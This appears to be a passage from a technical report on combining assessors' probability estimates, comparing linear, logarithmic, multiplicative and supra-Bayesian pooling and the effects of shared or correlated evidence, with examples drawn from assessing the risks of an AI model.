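If any assessor with positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the others report. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note this difference between the logarithmic and linear pools in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, which combined eight experts' opinions on the flow of steel through the US economy. They describe the linear pool as more conservative because it keeps every value that any expert considers plausible.

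No later evidence can undo the veto, since multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. An assessor who reports 100% likewise fixes the pooled probability at 100%. If one assessor reports 0% and another 100%, the formula is undefined, which is why Dietrich and List define the pool only for assessors who give every world a positive probability.

A very small probability can have nearly the same effect as a zero, so excluding zeros doesn't remove the problem. In the example with reports of 1%, 3% and 2%, suppose the developer reports one in a million instead of 1%. The logarithmic pool falls from 1.8% to 0.09%, while the linear pool falls only from 2% to 1.7%. A developer that wants to release its model can therefore lower the pooled probability much more under the logarithmic pool. An honest assessor's calculation mistake can have the same effect.

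The decision-maker could raise all very low reports to a floor, such as 0.01%. This limits how far one such report can pull down the pool, but external Bayesianity then fails near the floor. If an assessor reports 0.001% and common evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 5, applying the floor before updating gives about 0.05%, while updating before applying the floor gives 0.01%.

### Three requirements that conflict

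With at least three possible worlds, no acceptable rule satisfies unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together. The first two conditions allow only linear pools. Pooling before updating is equivalent to using a linear pool of the updated probabilities with Raiffa's new weights, while updating before pooling uses the old weights. The two orders can give different results whenever two assessors have positive weight, because those assessors can disagree both about how likely the evidence was and about the probability of harm after seeing it, as in the example with 37.0% and 30.2%. External Bayesianity therefore rules out every linear pool except those that give one assessor all the weight.

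Genest called the resulting consensus generally unacceptable because it ignores all opinions but one. Koliander and colleagues draw the wider lesson that satisfying more axioms does not necessarily make a rule more useful. Dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms they consider, more than any other rule they compare, yet it is seldom a useful way to pool opinions.

A decision-maker with three or more outcomes therefore cannot meet all three requirements. Someone can influence a linear pool's result by timing disclosures, or a logarithmic pool's result by choosing the categories. On a single yes/no question, the logarithmic pool meets all three, but someone still has to decide what counts as "yes".

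### Whether a group should behave like one person

One possible objection to external Bayesianity is that a group need not behave like one person. Bayes' theorem tells an individual how to revise their own beliefs, but when committee members have different beliefs, it is not obviously irrational for their compromise to depend on whether they meet before or after updating on new evidence.

The objection seems weaker when the pooled number serves as the belief of a single decision-maker, who should reach the same conclusion from the same information in either order. But even that doesn't require an externally Bayesian formula. A Bayesian decision-maker who considers two rival models equally likely starts by averaging their probabilities with equal weights. When the incident logs arrive, this person moves from 10.5% to 37.0% and changes the weights. Asking for the updated reports would lead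 to the same answer, provided the decision-maker remembered the original reports and reweighted the models.

External Bayesianity is therefore a test of formulas that use only the current reports. A decision-maker who keeps track of more information can be consistent without it, but it is still a useful safeguard for someone who receives only the latest reports and has no basis for changing the weights.

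### Evidence that everyone receives and reads alike

Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, describes the evidence in question as "jointly perceived". All assessors must receive it and agree on its likelihood in each possible world, but their priors may differ. The logarithmic pool then has an attractive interpretation, since it averages the priors on the log-odds scale and counts the shared evidence once. If two assessors start at 0.1% and 0.02% and both see a result with a likelihood ratio of 10, the pool gives about 0.45%.

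External Bayesianity does not apply if the assessors read the evidence differently. Suppose one thinks the incident logs have a likelihood ratio of 5 and the other thinks 2. If they update before pooling, the logarithmic pool multiplies the odds by the geometric mean of these ratios, about 3.2. If the decision-maker pools first, there is no agreed ratio to apply. Koliander and colleagues propose a looser axiom, generalized Bayesianity, which allows the rule to combine the assessors' different likelihoods into one. The logarithmic pool satisfies it, but this shows only that the pool treats such disagreements consistently, not that 3.2 is the correct ratio.

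Assessors can also disagree about how probable the evidence is given a broad event, even when they agree about how probable it is given each specific one. In the example with two kinds of attack, suppose new evidence is five times as probable if there will be a cyberattack as in either of the other worlds. The likelihood ratio for "an attack" is then 4.6 for A, who mainly expects a cyberattack, but only 1.4 for B. A decision-maker who pools their two reports of 10% for "an attack" therefore can't apply a common ratio afterwards. Asking a single yes/no question avoids having to decide how to divide the outcomes, but it can leave out details needed for updating.

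The axiom also gives no guidance when the assessors receive separate evidence. Suppose the assessors at 1% and 20% each run an independent test with a likelihood ratio of 5, instead of reading the same incident logs. Their new reports are again 4.8% and 55.6%, and the logarithmic pool again gives 20.1%. But the two pieces of evidence have a combined ratio of 25, which would raise the original pool of 4.8% to about 56%. Dietrich and List conclude that external Bayesianity is no longer compelling here, because identical changes in the reports no longer represent a single piece of information. If only one assessor had run a test, the logarithmic pool would have multiplied the odds by only √5, or about 2.2, instead of the full 5.

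## Private evidence and the multiplicative pool

A rule for pooling private evidence has to give each assessor's findings full weight, which the logarithmic pool does not do. One way to find such a rule is to start with the full Bayesian answer and simplify it.

### Treating reports as data

The full answer, in which the decision-maker updates a prior on the reports themselves, is called supra-Bayesian pooling:

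posterior odds = prior odds × P(p₁, …, pₘ if the harm happens) / P(p₁, …, pₘ if it does not)

The fraction compares how probable this exact set of reports is in the two cases. Dietrich and List credit the approach to Morris (1974), while Easwaran and colleagues trace it to Winkler (1968).

The decision-maker can interpret a report using the institute's past reports instead of adopting the stated probability. Suppose an institute has reported a 5% probability of danger for 40% of the models that turned out to be dangerous and for 10% of those that turned out to be harmless. A report of 5% then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a prior of 1% to 3.9%. If the institute had also reported 5% for 40% of the harmless models, the report would carry no information.

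A second institute with the same record also reports 5%. If their reports are independent given the outcome, both report 5% for 16% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. The combined ratio is 16, and the probability rises to 13.9%. If they always report 5% for the same models, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability at 3.9%. The institutes' separate records are consistent with both cases, so the decision-maker needs the joint probability of the reports.

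In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) adopt the prevailing view that this method is the gold standard for learning from other people. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich objects that it yields an outside planner's beliefs rather than the group's. This is not a drawback here, because the decision-maker is an outsider.

The joint probabilities are hard to estimate because there have been few or no AI catastrophes. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) uses the Bayesian answer as its benchmark but assumes that neither the experts nor the person combining their forecasts knows the whole joint distribution.

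Researchers usually replace the missing distribution with a simple model of what the experts know. Neyman cites Winkler (1981) as an early example of a model in which each expert receives a noisy estimate of an unknown quantity. For probabilities, perhaps the simplest assumption is that the forecasts are independent given the outcome.

### Deriving the multiplicative pool

Dietrich and List derive a pooling rule for private evidence from an axiom they call individualwise Bayesianity. It requires the pooled result to be the same whether one assessor learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. External Bayesianity is a similar requirement for evidence that every assessor receives.

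On a yes/no question, evidence with a likelihood ratio of L adds ln L to the log-odds of the assessor who learns it. The axiom says that it must add the same amount to the pooled log-odds. Since this holds for every assessor and every L, the pool must be a sum plus some constant k:

pooled log-odds = k + l₁ + l₂ + … + lₘ

To find k, suppose that nobody has any private evidence. Every assessor then reports the shared prior l₀, and the pool should give l₀ as well. This means that k + ml₀ = l₀, so k = −(m−1)l₀, and the formula becomes

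pooled log-odds = l₀ + (l₁ − l₀) + (l₂ − l₀) + … + (lₘ − l₀)

This is the multiplicative pool. Each bracket is the logarithm of one assessor's likelihood ratio, so the rule adds everyone's evidence to the prior in full, whereas the logarithmic pool adds only the average.

With more than two possible worlds, the rule multiplies the assessors' probabilities for each world, divides by the prior probability raised to the power m−1, and rescales. Dietrich and List prove that when every assessor gives every world a positive probability, only multiplicative pools satisfy their axiom. The result holds even for a single yes/no question, where the axioms behind the linear and logarithmic pools allow many other rules.

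The same formula follows from the supra-Bayesian method under two assumptions. The first is that each assessor is calibrated and starts from the decision-maker's prior. A decision-maker who knew only that an assessor had reported p should then also assign probability p, so by Bayes' theorem the report's likelihood ratio is p/(1−p) divided by the prior odds. The second is that the reports are independent given the outcome, so the decision-maker can multiply these ratios.

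### The importance of the prior

The multiplicative pool is very sensitive to the prior. The table applies it to the developer's 1%, the institute's 3% and the evaluator's 2%.

| Shared prior | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.23% |

The lower the prior, the stronger the evidence must have been to bring the assessors up to their reported figures. With three assessors, halving the prior odds doubles each of the three likelihood ratios, so the pooled odds go up fourfold. A decision-maker who is unsure whether the base rate is 0.1% or 1% therefore gets pooled odds that vary by a factor of about 100, even if the assessors' evidence is independent.

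If the prior is 1/2, l₀ is zero and the pooled log-odds are the sum of the reported ones. Easwaran and colleagues call this version Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Upco extends their formula for combining two reports to any number of people. Applied to reports of 1%, 3% and 2%, it gives about 0.0006%, because it treats each report as strong evidence against a harm that was initially as likely as not. This makes Upco unsuitable for rare events unless the prior is put back in.

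Easwaran and colleagues do this by choosing a "break-even" probability, which is the report that counts as no evidence either way. In their example, friends are planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If one of them gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, the others learn nothing new.

Assessors may also start from different priors. In that case, Dietrich and List measure each assessor's evidence by how far it moved that assessor from their own prior, and suggest using the geometric pool of the priors as the group's starting point. For example, suppose two assessors both report 2%, but one started at 1% and found evidence that roughly doubled the odds, while the other started at 4% and found evidence that roughly halved them. The geometric pool of their priors is about 2%, and their findings almost cancel out, so the pooled probability is also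 about 2%. This method requires each assessor to disclose a prior as well as a conclusion.

### Agreement as evidence

Suppose two people with independent evidence both put the probability of an event at 70%. If they both started at 50%, the multiplicative pool gives 84%. If they both started at 70%, neither person's evidence changed their estimate, and the pool stays at 70%. If they both started at 80%, both found evidence against the event, and the pool falls to 58%.

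Easwaran and colleagues use "synergy" for cases where the updated probability lies outside the range of the original reports. A linear pool can never produce synergy. Synergy also conflicts with unanimity preservation, the requirement that the pool return any probability that everyone reports. This requirement is sensible when everyone has the same evidence, because their shared conclusion already reflects all of it. But when the evidence is private, no single report reflects everything the group knows. A rule that always preserves unanimity can never make you more confident when a colleague independently reaches the same figure as you.

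In an example from the same paper, you and a companion watch a horse race and are each 80% confident that horse A won. If your companion is more likely to report 80% when A has won than when A has lost, the report is evidence for A, and by Bayes' theorem your confidence should rise above 80%. This holds only if the report still favours A after you take into account what you saw yourself. If you had both seen only the same misleading photograph of the finish, you could have predicted your companion's answer, and hearing it should not change your confidence.

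The strength of the effect depends heavily on how independent the judgments are. Easwaran and colleagues consider a unanimous verdict from ten jurors who are each right 80% of the time. Each juror multiplies the odds by 4, so with a prior of 1/2, the ten together give odds of about a million to one. A vote of 1,010 to 1,000 would give the same odds, because opposing votes cancel out. This calculation is correct if the jurors' errors are independent, though most people would probably trust the ten unanimous jurors more. Real jurors hear the same witnesses, so their unanimity justifies much less confidence than a million to one.

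### Counting shared evidence more than once

To see what happens when evidence overlaps, suppose that every assessor's report includes shared evidence that adds s to the log-odds, as well as private evidence that adds eᵢ. The correct answer and the multiplicative pool are then

correct log-odds = l₀ + s + e₁ + … + eₘ

multiplicative pool = l₀ + ms + e₁ + … + eₘ

The pool counts the shared evidence m times. Suppose three assessors start at 0.1% and read the same test logs, which have a likelihood ratio of 10. They have no other evidence, so all three report about 1%, which is the right answer. The multiplicative pool multiplies the prior odds by 10 × 10 × 10 and gives 50%.

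If the decision-maker knows what evidence the assessors share, they can correct for it by replacing l₀ with l₀ + s in the formula, which makes the shared evidence part of the starting point. Easwaran and colleagues describe three people who discuss a question and agree on 70%. Two of them then gather evidence separately, and each arrives at 80%. Starting from 70%, the combined probability is about 87%. In the test-log example, starting from 1% gives 1%.

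Conversation can also turn private evidence into shared evidence. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, P, Q and R start with a prior of 1/2 in some claim and update on independent evidence, P to 80% and Q and R to 60% each. Combining the three credences gives 90%. But if Q and R first update on each other's views, both will report 69%. If P then combines their new reports as though they were independent, the result is 95%, the same as if P had met four people at 60%. A decision-maker can avoid this double counting by collecting the reports before the assessors talk to each other.

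Evidence can also be private without being independent. Dietrich argues that a theory of group belief can't consider only public information, because two people almost never learn exactly the same thing. For example, Anne and Peter both see a car arrive, but from slightly different angles. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would still be a mistake, because if a trick of the light fooled Anne, it probably fooled Peter too.

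### What a single probability leaves out

So far, each assessor has reported one number for one event, but a more detailed report can preserve evidence that a single number leaves out. Suppose someone rolls a fair die in secret. A learns that the result is at least 3, and B learns that it is even, so between them they know it is 4 or 6.

If they report a probability for every face, A gives 1/4 to each of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and B gives 1/3 to each of 2, 4 and 6. The logarithmic pool gives zero to any face that either has ruled out. The geometric means of their probabilities for 4 and 6 are equal, so each face gets 1/2 after rescaling, which is correct.

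If they report only the probability of "4 or 6", A says 1/2 and B says 2/3. The odds are 1 and 2, with a geometric mean of √2, so the pooled probability is about 59%.

| Rule | Pooling only "4 or 6" | Pooling all six faces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58% | 58% |
| Logarithmic | 59% | 100% |
| Multiplicative | 80% | 100% |

The multiplicative pool does better on the single event because it starts from the prior of 1/3 and counts both findings in full. It still falls short of 100% because the findings aren't independent given the outcome, since A's and B's findings can't both be true if the result is neither 4 nor 6. A supra-Bayesian who knew what each assessor had been able to observe could work this out from the two numbers, but none of the three formulas uses that knowledge.

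Baccelli and Stewart defend geometric (logarithmic) pooling by generalizing the result that it works with all six faces. They assume that the assessors share a prior, that each learns something true that rules out some possible worlds, and that each reports a full probability distribution. They prove that under these conditions the geometric pool always gives the supra-Bayesian answer, and that any rule that does so must agree with it in all such cases. The linear pool gives this answer only when all the assessors have the same evidence.

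The proof has two cases. If any assessor has ruled out a world, the pool correctly gives it zero. For a world that nobody has ruled out, each assessor's probability is the prior probability divided by a constant. With weights that sum to 1, the geometric average is therefore proportional to the prior, as it would be after updating on all the evidence together. This holds however the decision-maker divides the weight, as long as every assessor gets a positive weight.

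This works because a single zero vetoes an outcome in the logarithmic pool, a property usually considered a flaw. The veto also prevents double-counting. If B had learned "at least 3" as well, both assessors would give 1/4 to each of the same four faces, and so would the pool.

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg think this result gives the method only limited support. They show that harmonic pooling also gives the right answer in these cases, although it disagrees with geometric pooling elsewhere. They also note that when assessors have different priors, geometric pooling blends the priors as well as combining the evidence, and someone who wants to learn from a colleague's evidence may prefer to keep their own prior.

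Their most practical objection is that the full report already reveals the evidence. Anyone who sees that A gives zero to 1 and 2 can tell that A has learned "at least 3". It would be easier for A to say so and let the decision-maker update on it directly. This seems right for the die, and for any case in which assessors are free to disclose what they found. The theorem is still useful for explaining why pooling a single event goes wrong, since both columns of the table use the same logarithmic pool and differ only in how detailed the reports are.

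### Evidence that makes hypotheses less likely

Most evidence doesn't rule anything out completely, so Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider two people who want to know a coin's bias and start with a uniform prior. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different flips. They report their probabilities for every possible bias. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, but the geometric pool is the same as if they had seen 50 heads in 100, which is the right proportion but only half the data.

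The loss comes from the weights of 1/2. With weights of 1, as in the multiplicative pool, the result reflects all 200 flips. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) likewise describes Upco as adding the other person's evidence to your own when the opinions concern objective chances.

In Neyman's coin problem, multiplying the experts' two reports of 2/3 gives 4/5 instead of the correct 3/4. If the experts instead report their distributions over the coin's bias, the multiplicative pool gives 3/4, because the flips are independent given the bias. A decision-maker can therefore sometimes handle correlated evidence by asking experts about the common cause of the correlation.

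Full weights are risky if the same people pool more than once. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, two people each flip the coin, pool their opinions, flip again and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice. By the second round, both opinions already include both of the first flips, so the multiplicative pool counts those flips twice. The result is what they would believe after two heads in six flips, when they saw one head in four. Weights of 1/2 keep the proportion of heads at 1/4 but understate how much data there is.

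### Evidence that works only in combination

Each assessor's probability moved in the right direction in the die example, but neither probability changes in the earlier example of two random bits, known as the exclusive-or case. In a practical version, one engineer on a space mission might know whether the navigation software sends data in metric or imperial units, while another knows which units the thruster software expects. The mission fails if the units differ. If all four combinations are equally likely beforehand, each engineer puts the probability of failure at 1/2, whatever units their own software uses.

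Every pool in this report gives 1/2 for these reports, and so does the supra-Bayesian method, because the engineers would have said 1/2 in any case. The two facts are independent, but not given the outcome, because once you know that the mission will fail, you can infer either fact from the other.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses the exclusive-or case to show that no way of combining forecasts can guarantee a worthwhile improvement on the prior if the experts' information may take any form. To get a guarantee, the paper assumes a form of informational substitutes: roughly, each additional expert's information is worth less the more the decision-maker already has. The engineers' information has the opposite property, because the first fact is worth nothing without the second.

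More detailed reports solve the problem here too, though asking the engineers which units their software uses would be quicker. If the engineers give probabilities for all four combinations of units, each engineer rules out two, and the logarithmic and multiplicative pools both identify the true combination.

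## How overlap determines the weight of agreement

Suppose the prior probability of a harm is 1%, and the developer, the institute and the outside evaluator each report 3%. If all three used the same evidence, the combined probability is 3%. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the multiplicative pool gives 22.5%. Most groups of assessors share some evidence but not all of it, so the correct combined probability depends on how much they share and what the shared evidence showed.

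### When the decision-maker knows what the shared evidence showed

As in the earlier test-log example, the decision-maker can make the shared evidence part of the starting point. Let s now be the log-odds that the shared evidence alone would justify, with the prior included. If the private evidence is independent given both the outcome and the shared evidence, s takes the place of the prior in the multiplicative pool:

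pooled log-odds = s + (l₁ − s) + … + (lₘ − s) = l₁ + … + lₘ − (m−1)s

The last term removes the extra counts of the shared evidence. The table applies the formula to three reports of 3%, with a prior of 1%.

| Shared evidence alone points to | Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Likelihood ratio of each assessor's private evidence | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.1 | 22.5% |
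| 2% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.6% |
| 3% | 3.1 | 1 | 3% |
| 5% | 5.2 | 0.59 | 1.1% |

Suppose three assessors who share a file each report a probability of 3%. If the shared evidence alone points to 2%, each assessor has also found something mildly worrying, and the three findings together justify a pooled probability above 3%. If the shared evidence points to 5%, each has found something reassuring, and the pooled probability is below 3% because each report reflects only one of the three findings. To tell which case applies, a decision-maker should ask the assessors what probability they would have given from the shared file alone.

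The amount of shared material doesn't matter in itself. Three assessors may have read a thousand pages in common and ten pages each in private. If the worrying and reassuring parts of the shared pages cancel out, s is still 1% and the pooled probability is 22.5%, provided the private findings are independent.

An error in s has a large effect because the formula multiplies it by m−1. If ten assessors all report 3%, the pooled probability is 57% if the shared evidence alone justifies 2%, and 0.03% if it justifies 5%. Each additional assessor who has read the same evidence therefore makes an accurate estimate of s more important.

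Sometimes only two of the three assessors share a piece of evidence, as when a developer briefs the evaluator but not the institute. The multiplicative pool counts this evidence twice, so the decision-maker removes only one extra count. If the briefing alone would raise the probability from 1% to 2%, its likelihood ratio is about 2. Dividing the pool's odds by this ratio lowers the pooled probability from 22.5% to 12.5%.

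For some patterns of sharing, the decision-maker doesn't need to know what the shared evidence showed. Neyman describes a result by Babichenko and Garber (2021) for cases where each finding is known to some of the assessors and the findings are independent given the outcome. The decision-maker looks for weights such that, for every finding, the weights of the assessors who know it sum to 1. If such weights exist, a weighted sum of the assessors' log-odds, measured from the prior, counts every finding exactly once.

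Suppose there are three findings, and each pair of assessors shares a different one. Each finding is then in two reports, so giving every report a weight of 1/2 counts each finding once, and three reports of 3% give 5.1%. No set of weights does this if all three assessors share one finding and each also has a private one. The private findings would require every weight to be 1, but the shared finding would require the weights to sum to 1. In that case, the decision-maker needs to know s.

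### When the decision-maker knows only how much is shared

Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, works out a case in which two investigators want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution whose variance they know. One has 30 observations with an average of 3.93, and the other has 40 with an average of 4.25. They know that ten observations are in both samples, but not which ten.

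The best estimate weights each investigator's average by the number of observations that only that investigator has, 20 and 30, which gives 4.122. The investigators have 60 different observations between them, but because they can't identify the shared ones, their estimate is only as precise as one from about 54.5.

If each investigator has n observations and they share a fraction ρ of them, Zeckhauser's result simplifies to an effective sample size of 2n/(1+ρ). For example, two samples of 40 that share half their observations have an effective sample size of about 53.

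A similar factor applies to probabilities. In Neyman's model, each assessor sees a signal τᵢ with a normally distributed error. The signal has mean μᵢ if the harm will happen and −μᵢ if it won't, and its variance is σᵢ² in both cases. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the signal's likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is

(τᵢ + μᵢ)²/2σᵢ² − (τᵢ − μᵢ)²/2σᵢ² = 2μᵢτᵢ/σᵢ²

An assessor's report therefore reveals the signal exactly. Neyman shows that the best way to combine the reports is to take a weighted sum of their log-odds, with weights that depend on how the errors are correlated. Neyman assumes a prior of 1/2. For any other prior, the decision-maker subtracts the prior log-odds, l₀, from each report's log-odds before weighting them, then adds l₀ back to the sum.

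The weights are easy to derive if the assessors are equally good, so that all have the same μ and σ, and any two have the same correlation ρ. By symmetry, every signal gets the same weight, so only the average signal matters. Its mean is still μ or −μ. To find its variance, add the m variances of σ² and the m(m−1) covariances of ρσ², and divide by m². The result is σ²(1+(m−1)ρ)/m. Using this in place of σᵢ² in the formula for a single signal gives

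pooled log-odds = l₀ + α × (average log-odds − l₀), where α = m/(1+(m−1)ρ)

The pooled log-odds should be α times as far from the prior as the average log-odds is. The factor α equals m when ρ = 0, which gives the multiplicative pool, and 1 when ρ = 1, which gives the logarithmic pool. If three assessors each report 3% and the prior is 1%, a correlation of 0.5 gives an α of 1.5 and a pooled probability of 5.1%, while a correlation of 0.8 gives an α of about 1.15 and a pooled probability of 3.5%.

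For any ρ between 0 and 1, the factor is at least 1, so this rule never turns three reports of 3% into 1.1%. The exact formula can produce that result because it uses what the shared evidence showed, while ρ describes only how closely the errors are related. At a correlation of 0.5, the rule gives the same answer as the exact formula if the shared evidence pointed to about 2.3%. A decision-maker who later learns that the shared evidence pointed to 5% should switch to the exact formula.

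The correlation ρ must be conditional on the outcome. Two good assessors tend to agree because both are often right. Suppose μ = σ for both and their errors are independent, so ρ is 0. Their signals still have an overall correlation of 0.5 if half of all cases end in harm, and about 0.04 if only 1% do. Using the overall correlation in the formula would treat the assessors' accuracy as shared error and give their agreement too little weight.

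The result also depends heavily on ρ, which is hard to estimate. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) developed an earlier normal model with dependent experts and noted that its combined distribution was quite sensitive to the dependence. In the 3% example, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.2 roughly doubles the pooled probability, from 5.1% to 10%.

### The limit on what more assessors can add

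Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, study sources that estimate an unknown quantity with correlated errors, and ask how many independent sources would be equally informative. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for this number when experts are equally accurate and equally correlated. It is again m/(1+(m−1)ρ), so the factor α is also the effective number of assessors.

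As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never reaches it. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of assessors is worth as much as two independent ones. Each assessor's error is the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging over more assessors shrinks the individual part toward zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. Even an unlimited panel's average would therefore have error variance ρσ², the same as the average of 1/ρ independent assessors.

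The next table shows the pooled probability when every assessor reports 3% and the prior is 1%.

| Correlation ρ | Three assessors | Ten assessors | Unlimited assessors | Limit on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 99.9% | 100% | None |
| 0.2 | 10% | 35% | 73% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.8, going from three assessors to ten hardly changes the result. At 0.2 the seven extra assessors change it a great deal, so it is worth estimating the correlation before commissioning more assessments. The top row also shows how misleading it can be to assume independence. Ten reports of 3% would make the harm almost certain if they were independent, but at a correlation of only 0.2 the probability of harm is about one in three.

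Clemen and Winkler call the upper bounds "remarkably low", and measured correlations between experts suggest why. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. All had the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. At that value of ρ, the thirteen are worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures may overstate ρ to the extent that the experts agreed because they were right.

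Assessors' judgments can be highly correlated even if the assessors have read none of the same material. Broomell and Budescu model experts who base their opinions on cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue and make no random errors, the correlation between their opinions equals the correlation between the cues. The separate tests that an institute and an evaluator run on the same AI model may be correlated cues of this kind.

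A decision-maker choosing whom to consult may do better with an assessor who makes different errors than with one who has a better record. Broomell and Budescu cite a result by Hogarth (1978) that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than adding those with the highest individual accuracy. For example, three equally good assessors whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 have an effective number of 1.15. Adding a fourth with the same quality and correlation raises this to 1.18. Adding instead a fourth who is only half as informative but has independent errors would raise it to 1.65.

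Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that m dependent experts are worth the same as k independent ones, where k is at most m. Jacobs gives an exact value for k in some cases and only bounds in others. Jacobs recommends either training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent or using combination methods that account for the dependence.

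### When an assessor gets a negative weight

If assessors differ in quality or in how closely they correlate with each other, Neyman's weights also differ, and some can be negative. A higher report from an assessor with a negative weight lowers the pooled probability.

With two assessors, this can happen only if one is better than the other. Measure the quality of an assessor by d = μ/σ, the size of the signal relative to its error. The weaker assessor's weight is

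(1 − ρ × d of the stronger / d of the weaker) / (1 − ρ²)

The weaker assessor's weight is negative when the correlation is greater than the ratio of the weaker assessor's d to the stronger's. If the weaker assessor's d is half the stronger's, the weight is zero at a correlation of 0.5 and negative above it. At 0.5, the weaker assessor's signal is a noisier copy of the stronger one's, so it adds no information.

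Equally good assessors can also get negative weights, but only if there are at least three of them and their correlations differ. Suppose the evaluator's errors have a correlation of r with both the developer's and the institute's, while those two have a correlation of q with each other. The evaluator's weight is then

(1 + q − 2r) / (1 + q − 2r²)

The evaluator's weight is negative if r is greater than (1+q)/2, which is halfway between q and 1. This can happen when the evaluator based much of its work on material from the other two, who had little contact with each other. For example, if q is 0.2 and r is 0.65, the evaluator has a weight of −0.28 and the others each have a weight of 0.99.

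With a prior of 1% and three reports of 3%, these weights give 6.3%. If the evaluator reports 6% and the others stay at 3%, the pooled probability falls to 5.2%. The evaluator's errors are largely a mixture of the developer's and the institute's errors, so if the evaluator's report is well above theirs, their reports of 3% are probably too high as well.

The logic is sound but risky to rely on in practice. The evaluator's weight is −0.28 if r is 0.65 and +0.17 if r is 0.55, and few decision-makers could tell these correlations apart. As Roche pointed out, negative weights can also make the pool contradict a ranking on which every assessor agrees. Without a long record of the assessors' errors, it seems safer to treat a negative weight as a sign that the assessor adds little, and to set it to zero.

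### Different information or different mistakes

The choice of pooling rule also depends on why assessors report different probabilities. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) contrasts two explanations. The measurement error framework assumes that the event has a "true" probability, which every forecaster perceives with some random error. Averaging is the natural remedy because these errors tend to cancel out. The partial information framework, which the paper proposes, assumes that forecasters are calibrated and reason from the same probability model but use different information.

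Only the information forecasters use matters, and they may not use all they have. Two people may attend the same campaign speech, but one focuses on what the candidate says and the other on how the audience reacts. Their forecasts can then differ because they used different information.

Satopää and colleagues turn this idea into a specific model. Picture all the information relevant to an event as a large pool of tiny pieces, some positive and some negative, with a total that is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The event happens if the total is positive, so its prior probability is 1/2. Forecaster i sees only the sum Xᵢ of a subset containing a fraction δᵢ of the pool. The unseen remainder has variance 1 − δᵢ, so the forecaster reports

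pᵢ = Φ(Xᵢ / √(1 − δᵢ))

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. Someone who has seen nothing reports 1/2, and someone who has seen the whole pool knows the outcome.

If all the forecasters use the same information, their reports are identical and the pooled probability is the same as well. If they have no information in common, the decision-maker can add up everything they saw:

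pooled probability = Φ((X₁ + … + Xₘ) / √(1 − (δ₁ + … + δₘ)))

The numerator combines the evidence. The denominator shrinks as the group's information covers more of the pool, and this pushes the result towards 0 or 1. For cases in between, suppose every forecaster uses a fraction δ of the pool and any two share a proportion λ of what they use. The average on the Φ scale must then be multiplied by γ√(1−δ)/√(1−γδ), which moves the pooled probability further from 1/2. Here γ = m/(1+(m−1)λ), which is Neyman's α with λ in place of ρ. The table gives the pooled probability for two forecasters who both report 70%.

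| Fraction of the pool each uses (δ) | No overlap | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 70% |
| 30% | 92% | 77% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

If two forecasters each see a different half of the pool and both halves have positive sums, the total must be positive, so the event is certain. If they each see less than half, the part neither saw could still outweigh what they saw.

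Without overlap, every figure is higher than the 84% that the multiplicative pool gives for the same reports and a prior of 1/2. Most of the difference arises because separate parts of the evidence are independent of each other, but not given the outcome. If the total is positive although one part was low, another part was probably high. This negative correlation makes agreement more informative than it would be under the multiplicative pool's assumptions.

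In the model, the pooled forecast should move further from the average when the forecasters know more in total, and also when they share less of what they know. Satopää and colleagues infer that this movement should increase with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and decrease when they collaborate, share resources or face a harder problem. They suggest averaging the predictions of close collaborators, and moving further from the average for forecasters who study separate sources.

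They also compare the average with an ideal forecast that uses everything the group knows. Unless all the forecasters use the same information, the ideal forecast is more likely than not to be further from 1/2 than the average, on the same side. But in a particular case the average can be too extreme, because evidence that several forecasters share happens to account for most of their confidence.

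Whether assessors have the same evidence or independent evidence often matters more when they agree than when they disagree. Suppose the prior is 2% and two assessors report 1% and 5%. If they have the same evidence and differ only because of noise, the logarithmic pool gives about 2.3%. If their evidence is independent, the multiplicative pool gives 2.5%. But if both report 5%, the logarithmic pool gives 5% and the multiplicative pool gives 12%, more than twice as much.

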